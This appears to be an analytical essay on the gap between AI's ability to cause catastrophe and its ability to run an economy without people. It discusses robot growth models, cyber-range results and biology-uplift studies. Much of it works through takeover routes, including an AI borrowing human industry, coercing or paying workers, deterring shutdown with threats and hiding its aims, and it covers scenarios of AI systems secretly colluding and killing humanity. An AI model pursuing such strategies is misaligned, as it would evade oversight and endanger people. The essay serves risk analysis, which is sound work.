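Binder's calculation assumes machines that can do every job in industry, so it can't show how likely such machines are. The forum member who reposted Binder's interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), made this criticism, writing that the analysis shows rapid growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against such growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive but concludes that nobody should be highly confident that the growth will happen.

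Binder's figures describe how American companies made things in 2017, and a robot economy would make them differently. Binder thinks the estimated growth is therefore too slow. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and an economy that doubles every year would gain little from building machines to last 30 years. With such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Some older methods would also allow faster growth. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which suits an economy where labour is cheap and capital is scarce.

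The data could also miss a bottleneck. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested advanced chips might be too hard to produce in rapidly growing numbers. Binder replied that chip making needs only a small fraction of total capital and that extra factories could make up for long delays, but admitted not having studied it in detail. Another reader suggested relying on older types of chip, which are easier to make. These replies are reasonable for an economy that still trades and employs people, but weaker for a machine economy on its own, because an input can be essential even if it accounts for little of the capital. The model also leaves out foreign trade, which in effect assumes that American industry could make everything it now imports, including ASML's lithography machines.

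Robots' hands are another concern. In their interview, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoid robots are limited more by their bodies or by how well they are controlled. Lee stresses how many touch sensors a human hand has and how hard it is for a robot to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the main problem is control. Binder supports Cotra by noting that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Remotely operated arms have also handled radioactive material since the 1940s. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment, for instance with bigger knobs. But these examples only show that simple hands can do many tasks under skilled control, and closure requires machines to do every essential task.

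Lee's concern about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals itself, while a robot might wear out an elbow motor within a week. At Binder's prices, a robot would cost $30,000 and do about $5,000 worth of work a week, so it would have to run for six weeks to repay its cost. A robot that breaks after one week is a loss unless the repair costs less than $5,000. In the growth model, short-lived equipment raises D. If D rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the one-sector example, the doubling time goes from one year to 1.6, and at 0.6 growth stops. Engineers can probably improve on one week, but nobody has run large numbers of general-purpose robots for years and measured how much repair they need.

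Scarce materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mines have used up much of the best copper ore, and the average grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital for each ton of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Oil is a tighter limit, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. The limits from rarer materials are less certain. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the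 whole economy produces, although manufacturers would use less as prices rose.

### Growing fast while still needing people

An economy can grow very fast without being self-sufficient. Binder considers a case where machines can do 95% of tasks. All the workers could then move to the other 5%, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

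Lee expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. The remaining work would be scattered around the world, so moving the human workers might be difficult.

If people disappeared when machines could do only 19 out of 20 tasks, and the remaining task was essential, the economy would stop even if it were 20 times the size of today's. An AI that wanted to survive alone would therefore still need people until machines could do that last task, even if it already made every important decision.

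## Ways an AI could hold power before it can do without people

An AI could rule people while it still needs them. Every human ruler has depended on farmers, soldiers and clerks, and many have stayed in power for decades. The gap between destroying a civilization and replacing one therefore protects people only if an AI can't get what it needs in the meantime. It might try to use human industry, keep people working for it, rebuild from scrap, or develop machines that grow. People might also hand control to it.

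### Borrowing human industry

In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as it needed to. It would run on existing computers, take over existing machines, and use today's robots to build better robot factories. On this view, the AI would need to be self-sufficient only at the end of the process.

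Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would not be short of numbers, because a company can copy a trained model onto every computer it has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. Karnofsky makes a much larger estimate for a future system in Cold Takes. If training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training could instead supply

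10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work. That is about 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, or about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Extra copies of an AI would supply planning and research, but they could not do physical work such as mining ore. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans built an industrial civilization starting with nothing on the savannah, whereas an AI would start with that civilization's factories. The comparison shows that such growth is possible, but it is weak evidence of how fast an AI could manage it. Humans took many thousands of years, and they did not face opponents trying to shut them down, as an AI might.

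This route requires human industry to keep working throughout, so an AI following it would have to avoid causing the kind of damage it was already capable of. The plan could fail if a war or another AI wrecked the factories, or if people discovered the AI's aims too early. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the few places that hold most of the servers if they found out early enough. But the AI would not have to do much that looked strange, since companies already want more robots and data centres.

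### Keeping people at work

The simplest way for an AI to keep the human workers it needs is to pay them. Most would have no reason to ask about their employer's long-term aims. But wages are useful only if people can spend them, so the AI would also have to keep farms, shops and banks running, including many that had nothing to do with chips or electricity.

An AI that forced people to work for it would need enforcers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. An AI with human guards would have to keep both its guards and its workers loyal. Armed drones could remove the need for human guards, possibly long before robots could do the workers' jobs, because a machine that can threaten a technician is easier to build than one that can do the technician's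 work.

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people, in which case it would need much of society to cooperate. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether that number could fall to a few thousand, which Cotra thinks an AI might manage to recruit or coerce. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work, with people doing only the awkward tasks left over.

Lee doubts it, because those tasks are scattered around the world and the AI could not gather its workers in one place. The work includes climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to join fibre-optic cables. Lee does think an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but hopes people would not put up with it.

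A small workforce would also give each worker more power. Suppose an AI depends on 1,000 people, each of whom is the only person able to do an essential job. If each has a 1% chance of dying, escaping or refusing to work during a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance of keeping all 1,000 is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

With one trained substitute for each job, it rises to about 90%. The AI would therefore want at least twice the minimum number of people, but the substitutes would not help against an organized strike. Lee's objection is strong while the work stays scattered, but people would have less protection if companies redesigned mines and factories so that robots could run them.

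### Rebuilding from scrap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online exchange that an AI might not need human industry at all. He asked his critic to imagine that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving an AI as capable as John von Neumann, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots could build more robots from scavenged parts, and each time they salvaged another chip and solar panel, the AI could run another copy of itself.

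Byrnes pointed out that solar cells can work for 30 years. Many houses contain usable chips, and he thought data centres held hundreds of millions more. He expected GPUs to last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust, much longer than the 5–7 years Heninger suggested. Crude robots that students built for $20,000 could already vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

The AI would eventually need to make new chips, which Byrnes granted would take a long time. But he thought it could use a much simpler supply chain than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs down. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons can make finer patterns than ASML's machines, and Byrnes thought they were far easier to build. They are also very slow, and no company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with them to compensate, but an AI with no competitors might.

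The critic replied that logistics is the main obstacle to an AI takeover. Robots, chips and solar panels depend on a working civilization for parts and repairs. The critic expected that without one they would fail within weeks or months, and that the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI with at most two weeks of power. An attack severe enough to disempower people would also end the trade the AI needed to grow. The critic thought an AI that had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and few easily reached resources.

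Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. Home panels often shut off in a blackout, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and spare electronics. The critic admitted to having missed the assumption about solar panels, and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully, and would threaten human existence if its aims were misaligned.

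Byrnes and the critic were arguing about different kinds of AI. The critic was right about an AI that runs in large data centres, which would lose power within days. Byrnes was describing a future AI that needs about one chip to match a human mind. If each robot instead took 10,000 chips to control, 100 million salvaged chips would run only 10,000 robots, and the chips would keep failing.

The robots would also have to reproduce faster than they broke down. If a robot works for a time L before it fails for good, and takes a time T to build another robot as good as itself, it leaves behind L/T successors. Their number grows only if

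L / T > 1

A robot that took six months to build a copy would have to last longer than six months. If it did, 20 doublings would turn two robots into about two million. But in another discussion of the idea, one commenter suspected that each generation built from scrap would be less precise and less reliable than the last. The robots would then wear out sooner and take longer to copy themselves, until the process stalled. Nobody has tried it, so Byrnes's conclusion depends on a skill that no robot has shown.

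Byrnes's example also assumes that everyone is already dead. If thousands of people survived, they could smash a few robots and solar panels. Having many outposts around the world, as he expects, would help the AI, but it would still be weakest just after its attack. It would be safer to wait until it was self-sufficient. Rebuilding from scrap makes more sense for an AI that expects people to shut it down soon.

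Byrnes also asked why an AI couldn't gain power the way Joseph Stalin did, without superhuman intelligence. The critic replied that Stalin waited a long time, built alliances and already held a powerful post, and that he never had to create an industrial civilization from almost nothing. That last point is a good reason to think that replacing a civilization is hard, but it doesn't show that taking power is hard, because an AI that took over a working state wouldn't have to create an industrial civilization either.

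### Machines that grow

Chip factories and armies of robots are slow to build and easy to see. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argues that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would therefore need nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves. If an AI built ordinary robots to replace its human workers, people would notice and attack before it finished. Until then it would depend on electricity and a few data centres, which people could bomb or disconnect. Microscopic machines could multiply unseen, perhaps within weeks.

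Cotra considers a similar possibility, in which AI systems direct people and robots in laboratory research that eventually creates small, partly biological machines that reproduce. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some such technology eventually, but that it could take decades.

Living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves from common materials, but that doesn't mean an AI could quickly design new ones that mine ore or maintain a power plant. Byrnes's critic expects this to take at least a year of physical experiments. Such experiments are slow and failures are expensive, whereas an AI learning chess can play millions of games at almost no cost and always finds out who won. While it ran these experiments, the AI would still need people to operate its laboratories and power stations.

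An AI that grows its machines might still need chips. Turchin doubts that an AI could move its own computation into biological material. Byrnes disagrees, because brains compute and grow from ordinary food and oxygen. If Turchin is right, the grown machines could replace human workers but would still have to keep a chip industry going.

Turchin also describes a route that doesn't require nanotechnology. An AI secretly gains control of one country, builds robots there for about a year, and attacks the rest of the world only once the robots can support it. He thinks the building period is the most dangerous for the AI. Some readers replied that the AI wouldn't need secrecy, since companies would gladly buy a data centre maintained by robots and would supply whatever the robots couldn't yet make. Turchin largely agreed, but added that the robots would have to look peaceful. This weakens his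 original argument, because people will attack a robot factory only if they see it as a threat.

### Handing over control

People might give AI control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment" and argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot work without people. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate people and to avoid driving them to revolt, but it would lose that reason if AI did the work.

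The nearest existing example of a government that depends little on most of its citizens is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. It can use that income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might treat its citizens the same way. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they have work to sell.

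Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, which could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people cannot afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after deployment, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. That could prevent poverty, but it would not by itself restore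 people's bargaining power.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose their income grows by 3% a year while an AI-run economy doubles every year. If people received all the income at the start, their share after ten years would be

1.03¹⁰ / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%, even though they would be 34% better off. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If the price of land rose tenfold over the same ten years, people could afford only about 13% as much of it as before. Wages might give no early warning, since in one simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment* they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

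Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that might stop the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, and countries may choose different paths. Jedlička makes the same criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. He expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

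This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose power without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Which side is right may depend on timing. A strike works while employers need the strikers, and AI may take over office work and decisions years before it can maintain power lines. During those years, manual workers could still stop an economy that AI managed, but they might see no reason to if the population was growing richer.

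### Destruction as a threat

An AI could also use the threat of destruction to protect itself without ever attacking. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines AI systems gaining control of a "headquarters", a place with its own servers and factories. They might have enough weapons and human allies there to deter governments from attacking, as some small countries do today. Meanwhile, they could build the industry they still needed to do without people, which takes much longer to develop than the ability to destroy.

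Suppose people think there is a probability q that the AI will carry out its threat, which would do harm H. Leaving the AI alone costs them C. If they could otherwise stop it, they have reason to hold back when

qH > C

If H is 1,000 and C is 1, even a 0.2% chance (q) that the AI means its threat is enough to deter people. But C should include what the AI might do with the extra time. If leaving it alone raises the chance of a permanent takeover by five percentage points, and a takeover would be as bad as 10,000 on the same scale, C becomes 501. People should then hold back only if q is above about 50%. A government that left the takeover risk out of C would give in to many threats it should resist.

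A dependent AI would find it hard to make q that high. If it threatened to destroy the power grid and people refused its demands, carrying out the threat would cut off its own electricity and gain it nothing, so people might conclude that it was bluffing. The threat would be more believable when dependence gave the AI little reason to hold back, such as when it expected people to shut it down anyway or when the damage would fall on a region it did not need. People might also believe the threat if they did not know how dependent the AI was.

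For the same reason, an AI could more easily deter an attack than force people to work. Governments could stop sending fuel, spare parts and technicians to Karnofsky's headquarters instead of bombing it, as countries sanction a nuclear-armed state that they dare not invade. The AI would then have to keep its deliveries coming by threatening a disaster that might end them for good. This weakness would shrink as the headquarters became more self-sufficient, so a threat that people could safely ignore one year might be credible a few years later.

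### Infrastructure first, destruction second

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, combines several of these routes. In the version where AI companies and governments keep racing, a misaligned AI takes control while it still needs people, then kills them about two and a half years later.

| Time in the scenario | What the AI controls | What it still needs from people |
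|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Growing influence over its developer and the US government | Permission to keep running, since people could still "pull the plug" |
| 2028 | Nearly all its developer's computing power, and planning in special industrial zones | Workers to build factories, and trade with the ordinary economy |
| 2029 | A single successor, which replaces the leading US and Chinese systems | A few goods from niche industries |
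| Mid-2030 | A robot economy covering the zones and large parts of the ocean | Nothing, and it kills nearly everyone |

In this scenario, the AI considers an open coup in December 2027 but judges it too risky. It gains influence by giving useful advice and through ordinary lobbying, and the forecasters think their story would work even if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 it directs well-paid workers through phones and smart glasses as they build factories. By then people have lost their last plausible chance of regaining control, even though the AI still depends on their labour.

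By the end of 2028, the scenario's factories are making a million robots a month. If that rate doubled every year, they would make about 30 million more by mid-2030. By Binder's figure, each robot can do the work of four people, so those robots could do the work of about 120 million. That is more than the tens of millions of people Cotra thinks AI needs now, so the scenario has roughly enough robots if they can do every essential job. It assumes they can, because a superintelligence is designing them by then.

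The order of events matters more here than the dates. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on measurable predictions. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also from AI Futures, argues that events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. A later start would give people more time to prepare, but the AI would have the same reason to build before it attacked.

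*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the final step, arguing that the attack is far from certain to succeed if its targets also have powerful AI. This is a serious objection to a scenario that gives one side nearly all the advantages. But it assumes that some of the defending AI would side with people, and in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems have secretly agreed to work together against humans.

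In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), the AI attacks much earlier. It starts a war between major powers, then releases diseases that cause civilization to collapse, and rebuilds faster than the surviving governments can. Even this AI prepares hidden industrial bases before the collapse and relies on human collaborators afterwards.

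## How close AI is to each threshold

In AI 2027, the AI builds its own industry before it kills anyone, whereas in Clymer's scenario it attacks first and rebuilds afterwards. Which plan a real AI could follow depends on how many years separate the ability to do great damage from the ability to run an economy. The evidence about damage is recent and fairly direct, because evaluators can watch a model attack a practice network. The evidence about running an economy is much thinner, and experts' forecasts differ by decades.

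### Breaking into a protected network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack on their own. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed.

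AISI left a weak route into earlier ranges for models to find, but left none in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
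| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, only four months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model never fails, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Results from earlier in the year were much weaker. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version doubled that score. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The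 Cooling Tower result is more relevant to physical damage because industrial control systems operate machinery.

The Zero Energy test favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security staff were watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because such a test shows only what a model managed on one network.

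A second evaluator, Irregular, found a large improvement but a lower success rate than the first did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

### Attacks in the real world

Criminals and states already use AI to attack real networks. In early November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

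Attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thought good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency thinks future ones may be stealthier. The safeguards on public versions of GPT-6.2 Astra are less reassuring because anyone can download an open model and try to remove its restrictions.

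The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the bureau didn't name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. The warnings are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are spreading, but they don't show how much harm the attacks have done.

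Official uses of "critical infrastructure" also cover very different kinds of harm. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, while the FBI describes such attacks as already under way. The FBI counts government and law enforcement among the sectors, so its definition would include stealing police records as well as shutting down a power station, although only the shutdown could start a blackout.

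### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, an attacker who has broken into a power company's office network still has to reach the systems that control the machinery, understand them well enough to cause lasting damage, and do this at many sites at once, faster than crews can repair the damage. Zero Energy tested only the office network. Cooling Tower tested an attack on one control system. Townsend described a four-day shutdown of a British power plant, but it affected a single site, and its operators recovered.

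A rough calculation shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires an attacker to disable 20 sites, and each attempt at a site has a 30% chance of success, the rate in Cooling Tower. If the attempts are independent and the attacker makes one at each site, the chance of disabling all 20 is

0.3²⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 1 in 30 billion. With ten attempts at each site and no reaction from the defenders, it becomes

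(1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.56

AI makes repeated attempts affordable. At the median cost in AISI's test, a thousand would cost $168,000. But repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. If each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the whole campaign, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds with probability

(0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05))²⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the chance of exposure is 20%, the result falls to about 1 in 2,000. Detection could therefore matter more than the success rate of a single attempt, and nobody was trying to detect the models in AISI's test. None of these figures estimates the actual risk, because real sites differ from the range and from one another.

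There is probably no single date when AI makes a catastrophe possible. Some governments' hackers may have been able to cause one without AI. AI reduces the number of skilled people and the time an attack requires. A small group with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards could probably break into many organizations that it could not have entered a year earlier. Nobody has shown that such a group could disable many power stations at once and keep them disabled.

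### Biology at a computer and at a laboratory bench

The evidence on biological misuse depends heavily on whether the task involves physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult problems at a computer. With AI, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

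Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet, though the AI group tended to get further before failing. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

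Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, so a novice may still be unable to perform a technique after a model explains it. This probably explains much of the difference between the studies. But the laboratory trial could have missed a substantial benefit because so few people finished. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and their successors may be much better at working out why an experiment failed.

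Both studies recruited novices, so they don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills. Causing a pandemic would also take much more than a successful laboratory experiment. These results therefore give less reason than the hacking tests do to think that AI already enables a small group to cause a catastrophe.

### Why hacking improved first

AI has improved fastest at tasks where it can easily check its own work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how an AI writes a set of tests for the program it is building, then repeatedly changes the code and runs the tests until the program passes. The AI makes many mistakes, but few of them stop it from succeeding because it can find and correct them.

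In early 2026, Greenblatt had AI systems work on two large software projects this way and judged that they had done 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem that depended more on good ideas, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

A model hacking a practice network also usually gets quick feedback on whether an attempt has worked. Feedback on industrial work is often slower. If a robot fits a pump badly, the mistake may not show until the pump fails months later, and every practice attempt takes time and uses real equipment. This is a reason to expect AI's ability to do damage to stay ahead of its ability to replace an economy, and not to treat progress in hacking as equal progress in mining or chip making.

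### Robots and the workers they would replace

Factories already make humanoid robots, but the robots do little useful work. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra puts production at thousands or tens of thousands. Lee points out that dancing is fairly easy for the robots because it is mostly physics, while picking up a fragile object is hard.

The interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors good enough to record what a skilled human hand feels, so AI has no suitable data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses. Self-driving cars, for instance, use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of cameras. Robots may not need to copy a human hand exactly, but somebody still has to show that a substitute works for delicate repairs.

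Durability could be a bigger problem. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days.

The effect of short lives on a robot workforce is easy to calculate. Suppose the world makes 10,000 robots this year and an AI needs 10 million working robots. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, those could do the work of 40 million people, in line with Cotra's guess that AI needs tens of millions. If output multiplies by a factor r each year and no robot wears out, the number built after n years is

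10,000 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

If each robot lasts only a week, factories must make 520 million a year to keep 10 million working, which is several times the number of cars the world makes.

| Yearly growth in robot output | Time to 10 million, if robots last for years | Time to 10 million, if they last a week |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10 years | 17 years |
| Triples | 7 years | 11 years |
| Quadruples | 6 years | 9 years |

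Poor durability adds three to seven years, assuming people would buy robots that break so quickly. The times in the table also assume that the robots can do every essential job, which no robot can do today.

People still do essential work at every stage of AI production. Collier notes that a shortage of trained workers comes up whenever Americans discuss moving chip making to the United States, which suggests that even the most automated factories need skilled people. Cotra suggests starting any map of the production stack with TSMC's factories and the power industry.

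### What the forecasts are forecasting

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | A self-sufficient AI population | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median of mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and in winning wars | Median of late 2034 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by about 2046, median of about 2076 |

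Lee also gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. Cotra's dates for self-sufficiency come from Planned Obsolescence, and both parity medians come from Redwood Research.

Greenblatt defines parity in a field as the point at which losing all the people would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt applies this to everything from mining and construction to military strategy, so the milestone should arrive later than Cotra's even if the two agreed about everything else. They also start from different dates for parity in AI research, where their definitions nearly match. Cotra's median is early 2030 and Greenblatt's is early 2031. The roughly two-year gap between their production forecasts therefore overstates how much they disagree about factories.

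Cotra's forecasts are not fully consistent. Self-sufficiency requires machines to manage without people, while parity requires them to matter more than people, so self-sufficiency should normally come first. Yet Cotra gives self-sufficiency a 50% chance within ten years, which would put it several years after the median for production parity. Cotra may have meant ten years as a cautious limit, or may have changed estimates between the two forecasts. The forecasts are personal judgements, and Greenblatt says much the same of his, which changed noticeably within a week.

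Subtracting one median from another can also give a misleading interval. Suppose an invention will take 2, 4 or 9 years, each equally likely, and putting it to use will independently take another 2, 4 or 9. The median for each stage is 4 years, but the nine equally likely totals are 4, 6, 6, 8, 11, 11, 13, 13 and 18, with a median of 11. Subtracting the median for the invention from the median for the total gives 7 years for putting it to use, but the median for that stage is 4.

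Greenblatt points out that this applies to AI milestones, because each could take far longer than expected. His median dates for AI research parity and for AI that outperforms top human experts are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a gap of only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The same correction would shorten the estimated time from automated AI research to automated industry. It matters less for the gap between the damage and replacement thresholds, because the date of the damage threshold is much less uncertain.

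### Bodies, control and deployment

Lee's median is about 40 years later than Cotra's. They disagree least about how soon AI could be capable enough to control the robots. Cotra recalls Lee writing that AI might well have the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but would not have enough robot bodies to use them.

They disagree more about deployment. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. Cotra expects the AI industry to need no more than a couple of years once the technology is ready, because AI companies are eager to automate and could buy suppliers that moved too slowly.

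Lee's evidence is that robots have spread slowly even when they worked. Six years before the interview, Lee visited a university where Starship's small robots delivered lunches and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software could handle about 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to fix the remaining errors. At 100 situations a day, 99% reliability means one failure a day, while 99.99% means one every 100 days.

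Lunch delivery is weak evidence about how quickly chip factories will automate, because its profits are small and the demand for AI chips is enormous. The Waymo example is stronger, because a machine economy needs high reliability in thousands of jobs, many of them in mines and power stations that AI companies don't own. Cotra's estimate of a couple of years seems too short to automate all of these jobs, unless most are already automated by the time the last abilities arrive, as Cotra expects.

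Slow deployment still explains only part of the disagreement. If deployment takes 10 to 20 of Lee's 50 years, that leaves 30 to 40 years before anyone has a suitable body to mass-produce. This subtraction is rough for the same reason that subtracting medians is, but it suggests that Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robot bodies, especially their durability and repair costs. Cotra thinks today's bodies may be nearly good enough and that better control would make them useful. Lee thinks traditional manufacturing may never match some features of the human body, such as the way a cut finger heals, just as engineers can build an airliner but not a mechanical bird that lands on a branch.

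The examples of prostheses and remotely operated arms support Cotra's view on dexterity, but they aren't evidence about durability. A robot economy could use robots that wear out quickly if repairing them took few resources, so it doesn't need bodies as good as a person's. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that self-sufficiency could come relatively soon.

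### The interval between the thresholds

AI could plausibly enable a small group to cause a catastrophe between now and the end of 2028. The range starts now because the Astra models compromised Zero Energy so easily. It runs to the end of 2028 to allow time for the harder steps after an intrusion, and that end date also matches the NCSC's two-year warning. If defenders improve quickly, the date could be later.

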